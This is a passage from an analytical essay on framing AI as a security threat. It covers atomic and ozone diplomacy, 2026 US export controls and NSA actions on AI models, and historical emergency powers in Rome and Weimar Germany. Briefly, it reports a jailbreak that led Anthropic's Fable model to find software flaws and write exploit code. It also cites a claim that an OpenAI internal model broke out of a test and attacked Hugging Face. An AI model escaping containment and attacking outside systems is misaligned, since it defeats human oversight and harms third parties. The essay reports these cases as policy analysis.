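The Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb, began with fear of a national enemy. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop atomic weapons. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The work continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left because the original reason for it no longer applied.

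In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to treat the atomic bomb as a problem for everyone. He urged them to tell Stalin about it before they used it, because he thought a surprise would ruin any chance of controlling it jointly afterward. They decided against it that September, and agreed to have someone look into Bohr's activities and make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

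Other scientists also objected without success. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under James Franck argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that international control required and start an arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place instead. A panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition to President Truman. It went through official channels, and Truman apparently never saw it.

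The scientists had more success in public. After Hiroshima they campaigned against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic research, and Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead. But the law that created the commission, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also made information about designing bombs and producing their fuel secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also ended most cooperation with Britain, which had been a partner in the project and decided the next year to build its own bomb.

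Meanwhile the US government was working on a plan for international control. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which Oppenheimer did much to shape, concluded that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed an international authority to take over the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onward, after which the United States would give up its bombs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto the penalties in the Security Council.

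Baruch's speech to the United Nations on June 14, 1946, is a very clear example of macrosecuritization. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he began, using "quick" in its old sense of "living". If the delegates failed, he said, they would have "damned every man to be the slave of fear". Joshua Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called Baruch's plan revolutionary.

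The terms were less even-handed than the speech. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its mines while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks. Less than two weeks later, the United States began testing at Bikini Atoll, where it exploded two more bombs in July. Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*. The UN dissolved its atomic commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was a much weaker body.

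Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, reviewed the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes can attract broad support when a technology is frightening enough, but that some of this support may be shallow or insincere. That fits the American and Soviet leaders. In a summary of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work, Matthew Rendall describes Truman as only half persuaded by international control and writes that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

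### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were industrial gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them down and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops and sea life. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but production for other uses grew. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

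Governments acted quickly. Researchers were still establishing what had caused the ozone hole when governments agreed, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the chemicals completely, and richer members set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for substitutes. Every member of the UN eventually joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

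Sears's theory predicts success where leaders see a shared danger and no enemy, and leaders saw ozone depletion that way. But it's a stretch to call the Montreal Protocol extraordinary action. Diplomats negotiated it, legislatures ratified it, and regulators applied it to a list of chemicals. Members can withdraw after giving notice. Most of the public argument was about skin cancer rather than the end of humanity. Vuori notes that climate change was long "macropoliticized", meaning people treated it as a political issue for the whole world without demanding emergency measures. The word fits ozone as well. If so, emergency language about humanity contributed less to the success than Sears's list suggests.

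### How much of the difference comes from interests

The two cases differ in more than their language. CFCs gave no country a military advantage, and a few companies made most of them. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the substitutes. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring Americans about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2165, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. The agency expected American controls to bring well over $1 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, so the United States could have supported the treaty out of self-interest alone.

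The atomic bomb was the opposite. The United States would have had to give up its greatest military advantage, and the Soviet Union would have had to trust a rival that already had the weapon. Stalin had ordered a crash program within weeks of Hiroshima, and a better speech by Baruch probably wouldn't have changed his mind.

Rendall adds the explanation that people living under nuclear deterrence get most of its benefits, because it seems to make major wars rarer, but leave much of the risk to later generations. Each generation may reasonably expect to get through its own lifetime and leave the problem to the next. By the time most people accepted that the bomb threatened humanity, governments had already organized their defenses around it. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) puts more weight on political structure, finding that policy makers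 in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" such threats, or treat them as permanent.

Still, interests depend on what people believe, and the national framing did some harm there. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. The Franck committee thought other countries could overcome the American lead in three or four, and the Soviet Union took four. But secrecy rules and the chain of command kept the committee's members at a distance. If Truman's advisers had expected the monopoly to last only four years, they might have valued it less and made a more generous offer to give it up.

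So interests probably account for most of the difference between the atomic bomb and ozone cases, and framing mattered mainly by affecting whose advice leaders heard. Sears's theory allows for this, because two of his three conditions, the balance of power and the influence of domestic groups, are largely about interests and help decide which account of the danger wins. Someone who wanted to change the outcome might have to change those conditions as well as the vocabulary.

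### The national framing of "Situational Awareness"

Gideon Futerman, who writes about existential risk, applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's manifesto in 2024. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", he found only one that clearly meant the risk AI poses to humanity, while three were about an existential race with China. These counts indicate emphasis, not what Aschenbrenner would do if safety and speed conflicted. But the manifesto also states explicitly that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the United States must win. Aschenbrenner writes that the scenario that worries him most is China or another adversary stealing the weights of a model able to automate AI research.

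Futerman thinks this framing would rule out the safest options. If governments believe that their survival depends on having the best AI, they will see a pause as surrender and a joint project as sharing the decisive weapon with an enemy. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be far enough ahead to spend some extra months on alignment when it matters most. Futerman doubts that a country would use its lead this way, because officials who had spent years and trillions of dollars on winning would have to stop thinking about winning. He points out that the Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had gone, and that American officials in the late 1950s wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, the so-called "missile gap".

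Futerman also suggested that AGI might take much longer to arrive if nobody persuaded a government to pay for it, since Aschenbrenner expected it to be enormously expensive. This argument has held up less well, because private investors have kept putting in large sums without a government crash program. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that improvements in AI attract more investment.

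Among other objections, Futerman's readers said he had tried to prove a fact by definition. He had written that if national framing leads to macrosecuritization failure, it is "definitionally" dangerous. This is true but uninformative, because Sears's definition of failure already includes failing to deal with the threat. The claim that national framing causes the failure still needs evidence. Futerman accepted that he had worded the point badly, called the definition slippery, and said he could imagine macrosecuritization failing while states still took effective action. The Montreal Protocol may be close to an example.

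Another objection was that AI is too unusual for these cases to tell us much. Its differences from the bomb could make an agreement either harder or easier to reach. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki before governments tried to control it, and BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may not cause such visible harm in advance. But no country has a monopoly on superintelligence to give up. Futerman thinks this would make a halt easier to negotiate than the Baruch Plan was, because neither side would have to disarm first.

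Some readers agreed with Futerman about the danger but thought a humanity-wide framing was politically hopeless. They saw little support in Washington for any sensible action and hoped that national security officials might have enough influence with Republicans to change that. One asked what the alternative to Aschenbrenner's approach was if neither macrosecuritization nor a pause was likely. Futerman proposed ordinary governance, such as safety standards, testing and legal obligations, which he thought a national security campaign would undermine. The strength of that answer depends on how well those measures work. Another reader pointed to a disagreement about how long alignment will take, which no theory of framing can settle. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or two would leave enough time to solve it. If he is right, national competition is less dangerous than Futerman fears, but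 a short lead would be almost useless if alignment takes decades.

### National reasons for restraint

A government thinking about national survival need not race, though both sides of that exchange tended to assume it would. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety co-wrote, argues for viewing AI "through a national security lens". Its strategy includes domestic chip manufacturing, but also controls on where chips go and the use of espionage and sabotage to deter destabilizing AI projects. Threatening to sabotage a rival's data centers is dangerous, but it is a way to slow the rival down rather than race it.

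Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence is bad for the countries that do it. A country might lose the race, the race might cause a nuclear war, and the winner might lose control of what it built. They see little sign so far that China is determined to race, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, partly because a state that was falling behind might attack before its rival finished.

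A simple calculation shows when the referent object matters. Suppose a government cares only about its own nation, and that it values winning the race at 10, a joint halt at 0 and an AI catastrophe at −100. Let d be the chance that racing ends in catastrophe. If its rival has agreed to halt, the government gains by racing alone only if

10(1 − d) − 100d > 0,

which means that d must be below about 9%. A government that counted the rival's loss as equal to its own gain would get nothing from winning, and would prefer the halt at any value of d above zero. The two governments therefore disagree when the danger is small and agree when it is large. The numbers are invented, but people who make the urgency argument usually put the danger at 10% or more, and at that level a selfish government that believed them would also want a joint halt.

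A selfish government would not want to halt alone, since that would mainly give its rival the lead. Before agreeing to a joint halt, it needs to believe both that the danger is large and that it could catch a rival that cheated. Talking about humanity provides neither evidence of the danger nor inspectors to catch cheating. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, reaches much the same view about nuclear weapons, and concludes that protecting humanity will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security.

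National language still has a drawback. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), people who equate leadership in AI with national security turn policy choices that have several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. A government that thinks this way is less likely to hear the evidence that d is high. Futerman's argument is strongest on this point, and the problem resembles what happened to the Franck committee.

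### Who speaks for humanity

Sears proposed "existential security", meaning the security of humankind, as an alternative to national security. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, admired the attempt but thought it could make things worse. They worried partly about combining securitization with what Corry had called riskification. If governments treat every condition that might one day endanger humanity as an emergency, as they would under Bostrom's surveillance scheme, they could regulate almost anything on those grounds.

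Hobson and Corry also object to treating humanity as a single thing with a single interest. People face different amounts of danger and bear different amounts of responsibility for it, and colonial powers often excluded "savages" from the humanity they claimed to be improving. They fear that emergency measures could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They also argue that the word "security" is still tied to the habits of the state, so a call to secure the planet may introduce the idea of a global state without anyone openly defending it.

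Sears had begun to worry about this himself. In a conversation that Belfield recalls, he asked who defines humanity "and for what ends", and said that his own work had obscured differences. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a related complaint about researchers who speak of humanity as a whole but do not share most people's values. Vuori thinks macrosecuritizations are often framed to hide who is making them. A president who invokes national security obviously speaks for one country, while someone who invokes humanity can seem to speak for no one in particular.

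Hobson and Corry's article is short and mostly conceptual, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but the Baruch Plan provides some evidence. Baruch spoke in the name of humanity, and his plan would have left the United States as the only nuclear power until it was satisfied with the controls. Many of the Americans who drafted the plan were sincere about the danger, but the Soviet government still had good reason to think it served American interests. The same could happen with AI. The United States would have a voting majority in Forethought's international project, and it and China would lead the treaty coalition that Scher and colleagues propose. The Kenyan or Indonesian government might accept that superintelligence could kill everyone and still ask why the United States and China should decide what other countries may build.

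The shared interest is still real, since a misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone would kill the hegemon's citizens too. But people who share an interest in survival can still disagree about how much risk to accept, who should give up what, and who should check that they do. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, questions whether even survival is the self-evident starting point that most writers on nuclear weapons assume it is.

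Saying that humanity, rather than the nation, is at risk therefore reduces one danger and increases another. Without a foreign enemy, governments have less reason to hurry and less reason to treat an offer of a joint halt as a trick. In terms of the earlier comparison, this should raise r, the fraction of the risk that a plan would remove, because a ban works better when rivals accept it than when they evade it. When a national government abuses an emergency, its critics can flee abroad, and other countries can show that a different policy works. But an authority that acted for all of humanity would have no outsiders, so it would be much harder to escape or replace if it went wrong, and its failures would be more likely to be the permanent kind that q measures.

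How much larger q becomes depends on what governments hand over. The members of the Montreal Protocol spoke for the whole planet and gave up very little, because they kept the right to leave and the rules applied only to certain chemicals. An AI treaty could also let members leave, but its supporters would be reluctant to allow this, since a single country that left and built superintelligence could defeat the treaty's purpose. The rules would also have to cover computer chips and perhaps research, which matter to far more people than refrigerants do.

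## How far has AI been placed under security and emergency authority?

By December 2026, American officials had called AI a threat for years and had been controlling it through security agencies and export law since the summer, but no president had declared a national emergency over it. A government can take control of a technology in stages. Officials first call it a threat, and agencies then use their existing powers to inspect it, restrict it or put pressure on the companies that make it. Formal emergency powers come later, if at all, because someone with the legal authority must first declare an emergency.

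### Threat and risk in official language

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) applied Corry's distinction between threats and risks to 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the press. They called a text threat-based if it named an enemy and urged exceptional action, and risk-based if it proposed precautions, usually through ordinary regulation. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

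Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found both regulatory and military language in US government documents. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation made up 20% of the codes they assigned to the text and militarization less than 2%. In a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the figures were 3% and 11%, and the commission mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's job largely shapes its language. Most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term, so the administration may also matter, but they had too few texts to tell.

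Part of this result follows from the choice of texts, because a commission on national security will discuss the armed forces whatever its members think of AI. The coding also involves judgment. For example, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the 2023 statement on extinction as threat-based, although its signers named no enemy and asked for no exceptional measures. The study makes a more convincing case that an official body was describing AI in the language of threats by 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

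Governments also use the same words for different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China, published between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window 15 words wide through each set of texts and recorded which terms fell inside it together. They then scored each pair of words by normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how far the pairing exceeds chance:

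NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / (−ln p(x, y))

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two words occur together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always occur together.

In the EU texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "health", at 0.52, which fits a law that certifies AI systems much like machinery. In the American texts it was "robustness", at 0.38, followed by "reliability", both engineering terms. The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was most closely tied to "stability", at 0.24. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name. If so, a summit at which all three endorse "AI safety" may produce little real agreement.

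The American result is weak, however, because "robustness" and "reliability" each seem to occur only once in all the American texts. The windows overlap, so a single use of a word falls into 15 of them, and each of these words appears in exactly 15 windows. The European result has a sounder basis, with about 65 uses of "health". Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have securitized AI, but much of the EU's law is normal politics by the Copenhagen School's definition, because certifying a product before sale is ordinary regulation.

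Guo and Zhang found that responsibility for AI in the United States was spread across fields such as education, employment and finance. Within six months of the period they studied, the president gave an intelligence agency a central role.

### The NSA and Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help officials choose those partners.

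An executive order binds federal agencies rather than companies. Trump also specified that the section on frontier models did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, replied that the scheme was only partly voluntary, because companies could neither see nor contest the classified test. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The label has no legal effect on a company under the order, but once officials decide that a model is unusually good at hacking, they will find it hard to leave its release to the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the opposite concern, that dangerous models might escape review if major developers declined to take part.

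### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

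The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards. They had used it to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, less capable models found the same flaws and every model tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models so others could check the claim, whereas the government at first published neither its order nor its reasons.

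The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a license for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about customers in China, but never one this broad.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new legal claims in the letter. The first is that an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, is controlled technology. The second is that using a model over the internet is an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of software was not an export if the user never received the code. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access,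 which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the license requirement also applied to Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the requirement.

The letter also went through fewer checks than an ordinary license application. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had no interagency review and that the law didn't require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but need not approve is-informed letters. Kessler said the government had made its own assessment of the risk. As S&P Global (2026) reported, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that officials were increasingly making major policy through private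 letters to single companies rather than public rules that apply equally to everyone.

Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called the arrangement part of an "ad hoc" regulatory regime. On June 30 Commerce withdrew the license requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with its evaluators and computing power for its research.

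### Requests and promises

While Fable was still off, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). No law required OpenAI to agree, but it did, and it released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it gave to the government. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and opposed making it the "long-term default".

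OpenAI had just watched a rival lose its best product overnight, so it had good reason to cooperate. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary route.

On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In an executive order the same day, Trump told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing its legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The new name gives the government no new power over companies, but it could confuse the public debate, because a bill to ban superintelligence now sounds like a bill to ban AI.

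The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then set dates for carrying out the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Their commitments to the president are voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline does not break the law.

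In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on December 5, they announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop people from using their models to develop new attacks. The NSA had a sound reason to worry about publication, but it also had a conflict of interest, because it breaks codes and can benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about.

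| Action in 2026 | Binding in law | Voluntary | Informal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Agencies must develop the test; the NSA director applies the label | Companies give the government early access | Companies cannot contest the label |
| Letters on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic needed a license for any foreign user, for up to 18 days | Anthropic promised closer cooperation | Commerce warned that it could restrict other models |
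| Launch of GPT-5.6 | Nothing | OpenAI limited the release | The White House made the request during the Fable dispute |
| Accord and order on "Super Intelligence" | Agencies must use the term | Companies agreed to safety teams and auditors | The task force set public deadlines |
| NSA request on cryptography | Nothing | The companies restricted access to their findings | The NSA asked for a pause |

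Only the Commerce letters legally restricted a company, and they relied on export law rather than a declared emergency. AI had therefore come under administrative control, but most of that control depended on companies agreeing to requests they might have found risky to refuse.

### Security as a reason to go faster

The administration also used national security as a reason to speed up AI. In Executive Order 14409, Trump promised to have the best and most secure technology "deployed rapidly" against threats to the country. Three days later he signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to accelerate their use of AI and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also celebrated May agreements to put eight leading AI companies' systems on the military's classified networks.

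The government has invoked national security against Anthropic both for restricting its models too much and for restricting them too little. Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk" in February, after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Four months later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep its newest models from foreigners.

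Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that the effect of securitization depends less on who is supposedly at risk than on how officials frame the threat and which measures they choose. For example, requiring companies to guard their models' weights against Chinese spies would also make theft harder for terrorists. A crash program to beat China would do little for anyone's safety if it left less time for testing. People who want emergency powers to stop superintelligence therefore face a difficulty, because the officials who receive those powers might prefer to build it first.

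### The Sanders declaration

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". His prepared remarks cited warnings from Hinton and Bengio about human extinction (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*). He also spoke about jobs, privacy and democracy. He conceded that the fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

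Sanders's declaration had no legal effect. Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Congress has written many powers into law that the president can use only after such a declaration, and it gave individual senators no similar role. Sanders could only ask his colleagues to legislate. No vote followed, and his bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September.

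*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

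The bill defines superintelligence much more loosely than Scher and colleagues do. A system would qualify if it merely matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Some developers' existing systems could plausibly be illegal, and the new agency would have wide discretion to decide which.

In the Copenhagen School's terms, Sanders made an explicit securitizing move by presenting AI as an existential threat, but he asked for an ordinary law. Much of the public already accepts that the threat is real. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, though that doesn't mean they would support a ban, let alone emergency rule.

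Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats will control both chambers after winning the midterms. To become law, it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Only Trump could have declared an emergency with legal effect, and doing so would not have required him to ban anything.

### Control by small steps

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects government control of AI to grow without a dramatic declaration. In his account, security officials keep asking developers fair questions, such as whether someone could remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download, whether a paying customer could find a jailbreak, or whether a spy could steal the model from a poorly guarded data center. Developers can honestly answer only that such things are unlikely or would take time, which doesn't satisfy intelligence officials.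 Different agencies therefore add their own restrictions, one danger at a time. In *Locked Down*, Leicht predicts that these restrictions will usually begin as overreach, soften after protests and leave some control in place.

This resembles the routine securitization that the Paris School studies, but Leicht adds a reason to think the result could last. The printing press spread partly because no state was strong enough to stop it. Advanced AI depends on large data centers, nervous investors and the government's goodwill, so a state can take control of it much more easily. The state could then use the best AI systems to monitor everyone else's chips and software, which would help it keep that control.

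Leicht nevertheless thinks some securitization is justified. He points out that one of OpenAI's internal models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also expects models that run on ordinary computers to gain today's most dangerous capabilities. He would accept much more misuse in return for wider access to AI, but considers the security case too strong to oppose directly. He would rather divide the new authority among several institutions than leave it with intelligence agencies.

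Much of what happened over the summer fits his prediction. In May, Trump postponed signing an earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 that included a 90-day review. The version he signed cut the period to 30 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Opponents had won a shorter review, but the government still gained a review process it had lacked. Commerce dropped its controls on Fable after less than three weeks, and Anthropic came out of the dispute with new obligations to the government, though it had taken them on voluntarily.

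The case fits less well with the idea that each step looks reasonable by itself. If Anthropic's tests were right, Commerce took a model away from hundreds of millions of people over something that much weaker models could do. Leicht himself calls the letter an overreaction. He also says such restrictions generally stay on the books, but this license requirement did not. Kessler's warning that Commerce could impose one again did remain. An unwritten warning may be harder to remove than a rule, because Congress cannot repeal it and a company may have nothing specific to challenge in court.

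The Fable dispute may also have a narrower cause. Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration, and Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled it out. But the White House made its request to OpenAI the same month, so a feud with Anthropic cannot explain both.

Leicht, writing before the September accord, feared that oversight would move into intelligence agencies. The evidence since then is mixed. The accord calls for outside auditors, which is closer to what he wanted. The NSA's request to restrict cryptography research to a small team working with the agency is more like the shift he feared. But OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the request without announcing a pause, which suggests that large companies can still refuse part of what a security agency asks for.

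Anthropic, the company that suffered most from government control, agrees with Leicht that some control is warranted. It describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and a government that could not stop the release of such a model would be taking a serious risk. In its statement on the day of the Commerce letter, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted Congress to pass a law creating that power, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

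## What have emergency powers done to the states that used them?

A legal power to block unsafe AI models would be modest compared with the powers governments have taken during wars and uprisings. Those older powers are the main evidence for the emergency objection's second claim, that governments often keep emergency authority too long or use it for something else. The Roman Republic, Weimar Germany, India and Britain all put limits on their emergency powers, with results ranging from the Third Reich to a fairly quiet return to normal. More recently, researchers have compared emergencies across many countries.

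### The Roman dictatorship

Two consuls normally shared the highest office in the Roman Republic, and each could block the other. When the Senate thought a danger required a single commander, it asked a consul to name a dictator, and by custom the consul named someone other than himself. The dictator had a stated task, such as fighting a particular war or holding an election, and had to step down when it was finished or after six months, whichever came first.

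The historian Livy tells how Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and gave up the dictatorship after sixteen days. Livy wrote more than four centuries later, and the story is partly legend. He also describes a dictator appointed only to hammer a ritual nail into a temple wall, who began raising an army instead. The tribunes, who represented the common people, made him resign.

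The Roman dictatorship could be useful. In 217 BC, after Hannibal had destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene, the dictator Fabius Maximus avoided battles that Rome would probably have lost. Many Romans hated this, and the assembly gave his deputy equal authority. The next year, with Fabius out of office, the consuls fought Hannibal at Cannae and lost perhaps 50,000 men. Supporters of the urgency argument could fairly cite this case, because a single cautious commander had a better plan than the public.

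Rome stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. Sulla revived the title in 82 BC, after he had won a civil war and his army controlled the city. A new law made him dictator with no time limit, so that he could write laws and restore the republic. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and he rewrote the constitution to strengthen the Senate. Apparently satisfied, he resigned within about three years.

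Politicians soon undid much of Sulla's constitution, but they had seen how he became dictator. Julius Caesar was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, received a ten-year term in 46 BC and became dictator for life in 44 BC. Assassins killed him within weeks. The Romans then abolished the dictatorship, too late to save the republic. Sulla and Caesar held the same title as Cincinnatus, but they had effectively chosen themselves, and a task like restoring the republic had no clear end.

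### Article 48 in Weimar Germany

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution allowed the president to take the measures needed to restore public order, including using the army and suspending seven basic rights. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign the measures, and the president had to inform the Reichstag, the elected parliament, which could cancel them by a simple majority.

Friedrich Ebert, the Weimar Republic's first president, used Article 48 more than 130 times, mostly against uprisings and during the economic crisis of 1923. The republic survived, and Ebert did not use the article to keep himself in power. But he stretched it to cover economic policy, which had little to do with public order as the drafters understood it.

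Germany's parliament, the Reichstag, had the power to cancel emergency decrees, but this check failed in July 1930. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning could not get a majority for an austerity budget, so President Paul von Hindenburg issued it by decree. When the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, Hindenburg used a different article of the constitution to dissolve parliament, then issued a new version while there was no parliament to object. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats then tolerated Brüning's decrees because they feared what another election might bring. By 1932 the Reichstag was passing only five laws a year, while Hindenburg issued about sixty decrees. The decrees did little for the economy, and unemployment reached six million.

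Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. On February 28, the day after a fire at the Reichstag building, President Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 of the constitution that suspended free speech and protection from arbitrary arrest. The police used it to arrest thousands of Communists. In March the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws by itself. Every Communist deputy was in custody, in hiding or abroad. The act had a four-year limit, but the regime kept renewing it, and the emergency ended only when the Allies defeated Germany.

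Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on Article 48. The parties could not agree on a budget, and from July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together had a majority in the Reichstag. Without rule by decree, Germany might have had no working government. But Article 48 gave the other parties a way to avoid compromising, and Germans had become used to rule by decree before Hitler took office.

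### India's Emergency

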